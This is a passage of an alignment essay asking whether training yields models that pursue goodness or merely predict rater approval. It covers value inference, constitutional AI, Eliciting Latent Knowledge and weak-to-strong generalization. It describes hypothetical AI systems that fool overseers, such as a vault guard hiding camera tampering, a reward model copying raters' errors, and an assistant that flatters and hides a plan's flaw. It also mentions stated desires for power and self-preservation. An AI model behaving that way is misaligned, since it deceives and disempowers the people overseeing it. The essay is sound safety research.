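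Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had considered a similar idea before large language models existed. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes a page from Arbital, a website that hosted much of their work. The page suggests that a function which learns human values from evidence could be much shorter than the values written out in full, but adds that by 2017 every formal proposal for one had quickly failed. MIRI's technical agenda compares the problem to recognising cats in photographs, where nobody can write down the rule but people can write a program that learns it.

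### Knowing what is good and acting on it

Barnett's essay started a long argument about what language models had changed. He distinguishes three things: a system that understands human values, a function that people can consult about the value of an outcome, and a system that acts to promote what is valuable. He argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, brought the function much closer, because it usually gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and does what users mean. As he reads them, MIRI's researchers had expected such a function to be hard to obtain, so he thinks they should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they did. He thinks the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn values, because nobody can program them by hand.

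According to Barnett's summary, MIRI replies that the difficulty was always getting an AI to care about human values. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, thinks most of the alignment problem is directing a powerful system at any chosen goal at all. MIRI's agenda uses human evolution to illustrate the gap between understanding and caring. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't turn against contraception. They understand the process that produced them but still pursue other aims. Similarly, a model with the rater-model target could have an excellent concept of good conduct and use it only to work out what raters will reward.

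Barnett says he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about human value. A year later, he regretted his essay's careless wording and restated one of its main ideas, that language models usually follow instructions as the user intended instead of taking them to a literal extreme. This is a claim about how models behave, not just what they know. But a model with any of the three targets would do what users mean on ordinary requests, and would answer most ethical questions sensibly because raters prefer sensible answers. The output of the function Barnett describes could be what is good, what raters like to hear about ethics, or what a thoughtful assistant character would say.

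There is also a reason to expect training to produce knowledge of values more reliably than aims that match those values. Pretraining penalises false predictions, so a model that misjudges what people find cruel has a higher loss on many pages of text. Its aims, if it has any, affect the loss only through its predictions. Post-training adds a penalty for wrong aims, but only where they lead to badly rated answers. Where the targets earn equal ratings, a preference for short pointers would have to determine which one the model adopts.

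### Inferring values from behaviour

A mathematical result casts doubt on whether simplicity can do this. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, and ask whether a preference for simple explanations would reveal what the person wants. They call the person's behaviour a policy, π. They explain it by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, mistakes included:

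p(R) = π.

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward R, because there is always a planner that ignores R and outputs π. The observer therefore needs another way to choose between planner-reward pairs, and the paper tests a preference for the shortest description.

The rater marks down a warning about the hidden flaw in the coffee plan. The table gives five explanations of the rater's choices. Most people would offer the first, and the other four follow the constructions in the paper.

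| What the rater wants | How the rater acts on it |
|---|---|
| Sound advice | Tries to pick it but makes mistakes |
| Nothing | Makes the same choices whatever the reward |
| Exactly what the rater chooses | Always picks the most rewarding option |
| Anything except what the rater chooses | Always picks the least rewarding option |
| The reverse of sound advice | Follows the first planner with the reward's sign flipped |

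All five explanations produce the same ratings. Mindermann and Armstrong call the middle three degenerate and show that they are always among the simplest. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to compute π, and a few lines of code can turn π into each of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a constant c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. The last explanation negates both parts of the first, so their lengths also differ by at most c bits. But an AI that served the negated reward would work against everything the person values.

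They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record every human bias and its strength. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would contain such details for every situation. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so settling on one account takes information that the behaviour does not contain. The paper argues for this conjecture informally and does not prove it.

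The proven part allows a difference of up to c bits, and even a few bits matter under a prior of 2^(−L). If the sensible explanation happened to be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, a strict prior would favour it, and the reversed version could rank lower because of its extra minus signs. Only the conjecture rules out this possibility. The ranking also depends on the programming language, as Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge.

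Another objection is that scientists use Occam's razor in physics even though anyone can add two cancelling minus signs to a physical theory. But both versions of the theory make the same predictions, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. An AI that serves a person's reward function uses only that half of the explanation, so a wrong sign would make it pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

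The result applies less directly to a model that already has human concepts. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people often agree about what others want, and infer that people must share "normative assumptions" beyond simplicity. Pretraining text is full of examples of people using these assumptions, such as advice columns, court judgements and novels about regret. A model that has learned to predict such text probably represents the assumptions, so the sensible explanation of a rater's behaviour may need only a short addition to the pretrained weights.

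The result therefore doesn't show that the goodness target requires a long addition to a language model. Giving the model human concepts makes the sensible explanation available but doesn't make it the shortest. The degenerate explanations are short additions too. One of them, that raters want exactly what they choose, is close to the rater-model target and gives the model no reason to mention the cancellations.

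### Training on a single principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how short a description of goodness could be and still guide training. In constitutional AI, a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings. Kundu and colleagues reduced the principles to a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They gave a pretrained model, with no fine-tuning, a question, two answers and a version of the principle, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer being better. They trained a 175-billion-parameter preference model (also called a reward model) on these judgements, then used it with human ratings of helpfulness to train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

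For comparison, the researchers trained another preference model with principles written against five specific traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation. The model trained on the general principle was slightly worse at rejecting answers that showed these traits, but it detected conventional harmfulness better than a preference model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers rated the assistant trained with the general principle almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with principles aimed directly at harmful behaviour, and it stated a desire for power much less often. Recognising many of the traits required a large model, and performance improved sharply with size.

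These results support the first half of Wentworth's argument. The model that made the judgements had only been pretrained, so it must already have had some concept of what is good for humanity. The quoted phrase has 27 characters, or 216 bits at eight bits each. The actual prompts also contained fuller wordings and worked examples, so pointing to the concept took more than 216 bits, but still far fewer than listing everything that is good or bad for people would take.

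The experiment provides less evidence about which target human ratings would select, because many of the labels were based on the general principle itself. Those labels rewarded answers that the model judged good, whereas simplicity arguments concern ratings that reward several aims equally. Kundu and colleagues measured what models said they wanted and take no position on whether the models have desires. People still supplied the ratings for helpfulness, so the assistant could have learned to praise the coffee plan from raters' hurried approval, just as any other assistant could.

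The principles also involve the persona target. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to test rules for robots, adapts nine of them from Kundu and colleagues. One of the nine describes a character, since it is to do what someone who deeply loves humanity would do. Later work relies on characters more openly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish to guide their models describe traits such as honesty and care as well as rules, and *Open Character Training* (2025) uses constitutional AI to shape an assistant's persona. If a model learns to do good by playing a good character, comparing the lengths of the goodness and persona targets makes little sense.

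### Which concept of goodness

A pretrained model has many concepts that people might call goodness, including human welfare, kindness, obedience to the law and whatever educated writers currently consider ethical. Another of the principles in *SciFi-Benchmark* is that the robot should concern itself only with human welfare. An assistant that followed this principle would behave like one with a broader concept of goodness when asked to shorten an email or fix a program. But if a farmer asked for a cheap design for a hen house, it might recommend the smallest cages the law allows, while a model with the broader concept would give some weight to the hens' welfare.

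Suppose the pointer to human welfare takes 20 bits, and the pointer to the concept the developers intended takes 50. If both fit the ratings equally well, a prior of 2^(−L) favours human welfare by 2^30 to 1, or about a billion to one. Ratings of answers about hen houses could overcome this. Suppose that in such cases raters choose the answer that respects the hens 73% of the time, that the intended concept predicts this rate, and that human welfare predicts the reverse. Each rating then favours the intended concept by an average of

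(0.73 − 0.27) × log₂(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.66 bits,

so about 45 ratings would cancel the 30-bit lead. Collecting 45 ratings is easy, but the developers would first have to realise that hen houses are a case where the two concepts differ. Existing ratings may not help them to notice, because a rating records which answer someone preferred without recording why. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that the same choice can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons.

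A model given a vague principle will fill in the details from its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that this may favour the perspectives most common in the data, in ways that are hard to detect before people use the system. Kundu and colleagues also see it as a significant drawback that the short principle leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. They had finer control over particular harms when they used more detailed principles. In description-length terms, the added detail makes the pointer longer but excludes some neighbouring concepts.

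If goodness is a natural abstraction, there may be fewer neighbours to exclude. A network gains little by representing most slight variations on "tree", because they are useless for prediction. Variations on "good" seem more useful, because what people want, what they approve of and what they call good often differ, and knowing each helps to predict what they will do. By Wentworth's criterion, approval might be at least as natural an abstraction as goodness, because people's approval so widely affects how others behave.

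Research on fine-tuned models also gives some reason to doubt that goodness is a single concept inside a network. Wang and colleagues found a toxic-persona feature, which suggests that different kinds of bad conduct share a representation, but Li and colleagues found unrelated directions for bad medical advice and insecure code, which suggests that they don't. If good conduct is divided in the same way, a model would need several pointers to cover all of it. This evidence is indirect, because both groups studied bad behaviour produced by fine-tuning and did not look for a concept of goodness in a pretrained model.

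How much the choice of concept matters depends on what developers need from it. *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* argues that safety depends mainly on an AI's motivation to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour. This motivation need not match any human concept, as long as it makes the AI behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. If so, a coarse concept of goodness could be enough for safety even if developers intended a different one. For example, a model with such a concept might refuse every chance to seize power but still recommend the smallest cages.

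## The argument that a model of the raters becomes cheap as capability grows

How simply a model can target a concept depends on how it represents the world, which may change as models become more capable. A very capable model might represent a disease or a factory in terms that no person uses. It would then need a long translation into human concepts to act in a way people would call good, but only a model of people to predict what they will approve of. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and his colleagues developed this argument in 2021 for AI systems that answer questions, so it needs some adjusting before it applies to an assistant trained on ratings.

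### Intended and instrumental policies

Christiano (2021), in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, imagines a model that watches several days of video and then answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People write the training answers, and two policies, or rules for producing answers, could fit them. Both policies work out what will happen. The intended policy translates that into words, while the instrumental policy's prediction includes what the people writing the answers will say, and it gives their answer. If someone blackmails Alice and those people never notice, only the intended policy reports the blackmail.

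Both policies need the same model of the world. If that model is good enough to predict people, it already contains most of what the instrumental policy needs, and that policy only has to locate the part that represents what goes into the training set. The intended policy needs rules that connect the model's internal representations to words, and the meanings of words involve a lot of detail that can't be compressed.

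For illustration, Christiano supposes that the world model takes a trillion bits, and that the intended policy needs 10,000 more and the instrumental policy 1,000 more. Under a prior of 2^(−L), this 9,000-bit difference would make the instrumental policy 2^9,000 times as likely as the intended one. Mistakes in the training answers would give the instrumental policy a separate advantage, but the simplicity argument assumes there are none. Christiano describes the work as very much in progress and doubts that many of its details will hold up.

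### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a more detailed example, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out actions whose predicted footage they like. Some sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent this tampering somehow.

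The developers want to ask whether the diamond is really there. They add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. Two kinds of reporter then fit the training answers equally well. A direct translator finds the predictor's variables that correspond to the human idea of where the diamond is, and reports their values. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

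Christiano's *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* gives a formula for an idealised human's answer to a question q after observing ω:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here s is a possible history of the world, O(s) is what the person would observe if it happened, and P gives the person's probabilities for the histories that match the observation. The function Answer turns those probabilities into words. The human simulator computes this formula. The direct translator can use the same Answer function, but it replaces the person's probabilities with a translation of the predictor's internal state z:

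TranslatorAnswer(q, z) = Answer(q, T(z)).

The translation T can be short. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. T searches the points for the diamond and checks which of these descriptions fits the diamond's position.

### When simulation becomes cheaper

At first, a penalty on complexity seems to favour the direct translator. The human simulator must contain the whole human model of the world and a method for drawing conclusions from it, while the translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. Developers could increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for each question. For example, a translator that only finds diamonds needs very few concepts, but a simulator might still need most of the human model.

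Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, whereas the translator's can grow with the predictor. To report how many people are in a room, the translator needs only a short translation if the predictor models the room as solid objects. The translation gets longer if the predictor models molecules, and longer still if it models atoms or fields. They see no obvious limit to this growth, so the simulator could be the simpler reporter if the predictor is large enough.

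Some invented numbers show where the ranking would change. Let simulation cost a fixed 10,000 bits, and let translation cost 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, C. The costs are equal when

0.001 × C = 10,000, so C = 10,000,000 bits.

| Predictor's complexity | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million bits | 10,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10 million bits | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
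| 100 million bits | 10,000 bits | 100,000 bits |
| 1 trillion bits | 10,000 bits | 1 billion bits |

Under a prior of 2^(−L), the change would be abrupt. When the predictor is 9.99 million bits long, the translator is 10 bits shorter than the simulator and about a thousand times as probable. At 10.01 million bits the odds are reversed, although the predictor has grown by only 0.2%. Honest answers from one model would therefore be poor evidence that a slightly larger model will answer honestly. If the preference for simplicity were a hundredth as strong, the predictor would have to grow from 9 million to 11 million bits to produce the same reversal.

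If the simulator can reuse an existing model of humans, the crossover happens at a smaller predictor size. Most of the simulator's 10,000 bits describe how people think. If the predictor already contains that description, the simulator only has to find it and supply it with the footage. If this takes 1,000 bits, simulation becomes the simpler option once the predictor exceeds 1 million bits. In Christiano's example about Alice, reuse is possible from the start, so the instrumental policy is already favored. A pretrained language model is closer to the Alice example than to the vault example, because developers train it to predict what people write.

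The argument is weaker than the table may suggest. Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in every plausible case, so a single plausible failure rules a method out. They show that translation could become more complex than simulation, but don't estimate how likely this is. They also call their example of a predictor built on physics unrealistic, and note that it could not continue indefinitely because the physical world has finite complexity. Nobody has measured how fast the complexity of translation grows, or shown that it grows in proportion to the predictor.

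### Two answerers that share a world model

Reuse might help the honest answerer too. Hubinger, who worked with Christiano on the problem, considers this in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* by comparing two models with the same world model and method of deduction. The honest one converts its conclusions into natural language. The mimic treats the question as a string of characters, looks up what a human would say in response, and copies it.

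Considered alone, the honest model's last step is more complex, because it has to connect sentences with facts. But a world model that includes people should already contain a lot of information about what their sentences mean. Hubinger thinks it very plausible that the honest model could reuse this information and so lose its disadvantage. In the invented example, if reuse halved the rate of growth to 0.05%, the crossover would move from 1 million to 2 million bits.

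He also describes two cases where this fails. The world model might represent people as collections of neurons, and then no part of it would represent the meanings of words in an easily extracted form. It might instead represent human reasoning at a higher level, including its biases. The simplest way to reuse the connection between words and facts would then copy the biases too, and the supposedly honest model would behave like the mimic.

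Christiano had proposed changing the training so that the honest answerer would pay for itself. One network would have two outputs, one honest and one predicting human answers, on top of a shared world model. Training would first fix both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. It would then fill in the rest, keeping only versions in which the two outputs agree on the training questions. With Christiano's numbers, where N is a trillion bits, the cost is

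(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 bits.

The 11,000 bits specify both outputs. Using the honest output to constrain what the simulated people can be like saves 10,000 bits, since they have to use language correctly. The total equals the number of bits needed for the instrumental policy alone, so the scheme can at best produce a tie.

Hubinger found serious problems with the scheme. A dishonest model could use it by instead requiring its world model to predict one part of each training example from another. That requirement might determine most of the world model, including language, and leave no complexity for the honest output to save. He tried a version that checks agreement on all possible inputs, but it has to exempt questions that people can't answer. A network could then represent people as understanding nothing, which would exempt every question. He calls this the "rocks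 for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to that version.

### Humans who learn from AI

Another objection is that developers could improve the judgment of the humans being simulated by giving the people who write the training answers AI assistants that help them spot tampering and learn new science. A human simulator would then have to predict the conclusions of a better-informed person, which would take more bits. If this added 0.05% of the predictor's complexity to the original 10,000 bits, the crossover would move from 10 million to 20 million bits. If it added 0.1% or more, simulation would never become the simpler option.

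Christiano accepts that the simulator's complexity would grow, but gives two reasons it might not keep up. There may be a limit to the complexity of the best theories people can reach by doing science. The assistants might also share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case describing what they contribute would take few additional bits.

If people were better informed, the two reporters would also disagree in fewer cases. In the coffee plan example, if the assistant pointed out the missing cancellations to the rater, approval and good advice would coincide, however hard each is to represent. But Christiano and colleagues doubt that such help can always match what a network learns to predict. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, may find ways of predicting the world that are more efficient than any process that also explains them. For example,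 a network might learn to predict how proteins fold far more efficiently than one that could also explain the folding to a biologist.

### Whether translation saves computation

A penalty on running time might succeed where a penalty on length fails. To answer a question, the human simulator has to run the human model, while the direct translator can look up a result the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues find this penalty more promising, but the translator's running time can also grow. If the predictor's net has 10^13 variables, answering a simple question may mean reading many of them. A simulator that always needed the same amount of computation would eventually be faster as the predictor grew.

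The translator keeps its advantage if the training questions require difficult inference, because it can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to do the inference itself. Savings in description length can't exceed the complexity of the human model, but savings in computation can grow with the amount of inference the simulator would otherwise need. Problems that neither reporter can solve, such as reading an encrypted message in the footage, don't help. Developers would need problems that the predictor can solve but a simulated human can solve only with a great deal of computation, and translation would have to be the way to improve the answers that takes the least computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether such a dataset exists.

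"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising reporters that depend on the last things the predictor computes. The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out what the camera will show, so a direct translator could stop early. But suppose a skilled thief rigs the camera first and decides afterwards whether to take the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the thief may still take it. A reporter that answered as soon as it could determine the human's belief would finish sooner than a direct translator.

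The Alignment Research Center, which published this work, later offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals, 32 of which won prizes. Several proposals failed because a small modification let the human simulator pass the test while staying simpler than the translator. One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations consistent with the footage, so its answers would vary without being honest.

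Hubinger has helped to develop another measure, the circuit prior. It counts the gates, or elementary logical operations, in a circuit that does the reporter's work. A circuit has to lay out every repetition of a loop separately, so this count reflects computation as well as the length of the instructions. An improved version also gives the reporter credit for how much of the predictor it depends on. The credit is the size of the smallest predictor with which the reporter would still get the training answers right. A direct translator needs the whole predictor, but a human simulator needs only the part that models people. The translator then wins if

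translator's gates < simulator's gates + predictor's gates outside its model of people.

Suppose the translator has 55 million gates, the simulator has 10 million, and the predictor has 50 million, of which 1 million model people. A plain circuit prior favours the simulator because it has fewer gates than the translator. The improved prior compares the translator's 55 million gates with 59 million, which is the simulator's 10 million plus the 49 million in the predictor that don't model people. It therefore favours the translator, but it would favour the simulator if the translator had 60 million gates. Both versions are proposals for how training could work, so neither is evidence about which reporter ordinary training selects.

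### Models with human-like concepts

The argument is much weaker if capable models continue to use human concepts. If translation never took more than 8,000 bits, however large the predictor became, a 10,000-bit simulator would never be simpler. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that models would continue to use human concepts. But they could recognise only some of the structures inside large language models, and they thought the models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities.

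Later results give some support to the idea that human concepts are easy to find in current models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a usable direction for sycophancy very early in pretraining, and Kundu and colleagues got useful moral judgements from a pretrained model using a short principle. But these results concern subjects that people already understand, and translation should be hardest where a model knows more than people do. The same model might use familiar concepts for business plans but unfamiliar ones for protein folding, which would make translation much harder for protein folding.

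The flaw in the coffee plan is easy to translate, because "customers who cancel" is an ordinary idea that the model and the rater share. The rater missed the problem for lack of time. The growing difficulty of translation therefore gives no reason to expect the model to hide this flaw. The only reason to expect that is that the model can easily reuse what it knows about raters, and if it can do that, it can also reuse what it knows about good advice.

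### From answering questions to choosing actions

In human-feedback training, the reward model is the network most like the reporter, and the simplicity comparison applies to it with little change. If the reporter in the vault simulates humans, the system earns a good score for fooling the camera. A reward model that simulates raters likewise gives high scores to mistakes they would miss, but this affects the assistant only if such mistakes come up in training.

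The step about reuse still holds for the assistant, which starts from a network that can already predict people. Choosing the answer with the highest predicted approval should take no more machinery than choosing the answer with the best predicted results. But a policy that games the assistant's training signal has to predict the reward model's scores, and pretraining teaches a network little about one company's reward model. A model of the raters is a good substitute only where the reward model predicts the raters accurately.

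The goodness target may also need a model of people. A commenter on Hubinger's post argues that answering an open question honestly requires selecting from many true statements, and therefore knowing what matters to the person asking. A good adviser has to predict what the user of the coffee plan will find useful. If so, the complexity of modelling people counts against both targets, which differ only in how they use the predictions.

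The argument's step about growth is partly right. An assistant that aims at good outcomes has to judge the consequences it foresees. If it represents them in familiar terms, the pointer to "harm" doesn't have to get longer as the network grows. But if it represents the poisoning of a river by a chemical plant in terms no chemist would recognise, the pointer has to include a translation. An assistant that aims at approval can ignore the poisoning as long as no rater will find out about it.

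Christiano and colleagues also recognise that a system's honest answers to questions would not determine how it acts. They think developers could use such answers to build a much better reward signal, but a policy trained on that signal might still behave well only during training. Preventing this would again require a way to favour one policy over another that earns the same reward. They expect methods that favour honest reporters to help, though they have not shown that any method does so reliably.

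The original argument has no counterpart to the persona target. Pointing to a candid adviser, like pointing to a rater, need not take more bits as the network grows. But a character drawn from human writing knows roughly what people know. To warn anyone about the river, the adviser would need access to what the network has inferred, which requires the same translation as the goodness target.

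## When systematic rating errors outweigh simplicity

A preference for short descriptions decides between targets only when they fit the ratings equally well, and predictable mistakes by human raters can make the fit unequal. Raters may favour confident answers, for example, or overlook a flaw that takes ten minutes to find. A reward model that represents the raters can predict those choices, while one that represents good conduct will get them wrong. The rater model takes more information to describe, but that extra amount stays the same while its advantage in fit grows with every rating. With enough ratings, the better fit outweighs any fixed advantage in simplicity.

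Christiano, Wentworth and Yudkowsky have made versions of this argument. Christiano counted such mistakes as a reason, separate from simplicity, for a model to predict people. Yudkowsky's version is item 20 in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable" and concludes that the best explanation of their ratings is psychological and also predicts the errors.

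### A fixed cost and a growing one

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the goodness target takes 50 fewer bits to specify than the rater-model target. Raters choose the better answer 95% of the time. In the other 5% they choose the worse one, always for reasons that the rater model captures, and there is no other noise. The rater model then predicts every choice and pays nothing for the ratings. The goodness target can do no better than to predict the better answer with 95% confidence, which costs an average of

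−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits per rating.

In the two-part code, a target's description length is counted once, while its misfit adds bits at every rating. After n ratings, the rater model's total code is therefore shorter than the goodness target's by 0.286n − 50 bits, which becomes positive after about 175 ratings. Under a prior of 2^(−L), another 35 ratings would make the rater model about a thousand times as probable as the goodness target. If training favored simplicity a tenth as strongly, the goodness target's initial 50-bit advantage would count for only 5 bits, and 18 ratings would offset it.

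Real raters also disagree in ways nobody could predict from the text. Suppose each choice has a 20% chance of flipping at random, so that even a perfect model of the raters is wrong 20% of the time. If raters also make a systematic error in one comparison out of thirty, the goodness target is wrong 22% of the time. Encoding each rating now takes 0.722 bits with the perfect rater model and 0.760 bits with the goodness target. The gap has shrunk to 0.038 bits, so the 50-bit lead lasts for about 1,300 ratings. The table adds two more cases.

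| Systematic errors | Random flips | Goodness target wrong | Rater model wrong | Gap per rating | Ratings that cancel 50 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 5% | 0% | 0.286 bits | 175 |
| 5% | 20% | 23% | 20% | 0.056 bits | 890 |
| 3.3% | 20% | 22% | 20% | 0.038 bits | 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 20.06% | 20% | 0.0012 bits | 42,000 |

With just one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts, a gap of 0.038 bits per comparison adds up to about 1,260 bits. A simplicity advantage would have to be larger than that to outweigh the gap, and Carlsmith estimated that two pointers differ by at most 50 bits on average. But if only one comparison in a thousand contained a systematic error, 33,000 comparisons would not quite offset a 50-bit advantage.

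### How much of the error is systematic

We can't tell from rater agreement which row of the table applies. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they all shared a verdict and each departed from it independently, each one departed about 16% of the time, but the shared verdict could still be wrong. If every contractor preferred the flattering comment on the coffee plan, they would agree perfectly and all make the same mistake.

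Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical framework that separates several sources of variation in human labels, including the difficulty of the item, the bias of the annotator and noise from the situation. They note that machine-learning research usually treats all disagreement as noise. In the calculation above, an error is systematic if a reward model could predict it from the prompt and the answers. A bias that all raters share is therefore systematic, but one contractor's dislike of bullet points acts as noise if the reward model has no data on who rated what.

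More careful raters would not remove every shared error, because people misjudge even their own experience. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), a dialogue about Yudkowsky's twentieth item, includes the example of a day at a theme park. Queues take up 95% of Wentworth's day but perhaps 30% of his memory of it. Someone who rated days out from memory would consistently score theme parks too highly. Wentworth thinks a reward model can be inexact but has to be roughly right everywhere, and that ratings are very far from what people want in some kinds of situation.

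### Wentworth's window

*Alignment By Default* requires enough ratings to identify human values, but not enough to identify how people produced the ratings. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. The goodness target takes 30 bits to state, and the rater-model target takes 80. Either target is favored only if it describes the ratings in fewer total bits than the hypothesis that raters choose at random, which takes almost no bits to state and one bit to encode each rating.

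Without random noise, the goodness target saves 0.714 bits per rating compared with that hypothesis, so it leads after 42 ratings and until the 175th. With error rates of 22% and 20%, it saves only 0.240 bits per rating and leads after 125 ratings and until about the 1,300th. Random noise makes everything harder to learn from the ratings, especially the difference between the two targets, so the upper edge of the window is about four times the lower edge without noise and ten times with it. Wentworth expects that most objectives people use in training are such poor stand-ins for human values that even a little data is enough to tell the two apart.

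### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation describes the reward model. Its training loss is the second part of the two-part code, so every rating error it fails to predict raises that loss. The assistant gains from a rater's mistake only if the reward model has learned the mistake and the assistant's own answers give it a chance to exploit that mistake.

The network also has to learn the pattern in the errors during training. A model of the raters that would fit the ratings perfectly has no effect if training ends before the network learns it, or if small weight changes can't connect the network's representation of people to the ratings. The calculation also includes only two candidate targets, although there are many between them.

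One of these is a concept of goodness with an amendment. If raters' errors can be described compactly, a reward model can represent good conduct and add a short correction, such as "plus a little for sounding confident". Suppose the correction takes 15 bits and accounts for four-fifths of the systematic errors in the noise-free example. The amended target is then wrong 1% of the time, which adds 0.081 bits per rating. It overtakes plain goodness after about 73 ratings. The full rater model takes 35 bits more than the amended target and doesn't overtake it until about the 433rd rating. At 175 ratings, where plain goodness and the full rater model tied, the amended target beats both.

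With this target, the reward model copies most of the raters' mistakes without predicting anyone's approval. It would overrate confident answers on every subject. But if a new kind of answer exploited a different weakness in the raters, the amendment would not cover it, and the reward model would score that answer on its merits. There is less reason for a reward model to represent the raters themselves when their errors can be described more briefly.

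### Weak supervisors and strong students

To find out whether a capable model copies its supervisor's mistakes, researchers need questions whose right answers they know and the supervisor often doesn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, arranged this at OpenAI by having a small model stand in for the human rater. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, used its predictions on new examples as labels, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. A second copy of the larger model, trained on correct labels, served as a ceiling. They then measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

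gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one of their experiments, on image recognition, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or about 42%, whereas a student that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would have closed none of it.

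The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training computation differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | close to zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs closer in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

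Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, so they were not simply copying them. The result for the third task, the one reward models perform, is the least encouraging. It is also the hardest to apply to the choice between goodness and approval, because its "correct" labels were human preferences. A student that recovered the whole gap would have learned what the raters chose, including their mistakes.

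The students did copy some errors. A student that never repeats its supervisor's mistakes can agree with it only where it is right, so their agreement rate can't exceed the supervisor's accuracy. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above that limit. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy, which requires knowing the true labels, would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and about 5 on human preferences. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly. The fit argument implies the same sequence, in which the simpler concept has an advantage at first and loses it as labels accumulate.

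Surprisingly, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This suggests that greater capability does not always make it easier to model the supervisor. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. In terms of conditional description length, pretraining had taught the student a lot about the tasks but very little about how a small network gets them wrong. Human raters are different because pretraining text is full of human judgement and error. Burns and colleagues name this difference as a main weakness of their comparison and warn that it may make their results look too good.

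### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues tested this explanation directly in a smaller set of experiments. They trained simple linear classifiers on a mid-sized model's activations on science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features in the activations and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. When trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then made equally accurate labels by flipping correct answers at random, so that the errors were not systematic. Trained on these, the student became much more accurate than the labels.

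In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of the supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student roughly recovered the original supervisor's accuracy, removing the random errors and keeping the systematic ones, as the calculation with 22% and 20% error rates would predict. This is the closest experimental match to the fit argument, but it used linear classifiers with light regularisation (a mild penalty on large weights), which leaves little room for a preference among solutions to outweigh the data.

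When they fine-tuned whole models instead, the pattern of the errors again mattered a great deal. In one set of labels, all the mistakes fell on the longest questions. The rule "wrong on long questions" is very short, and students learned it much faster than they learned a small model's natural errors.

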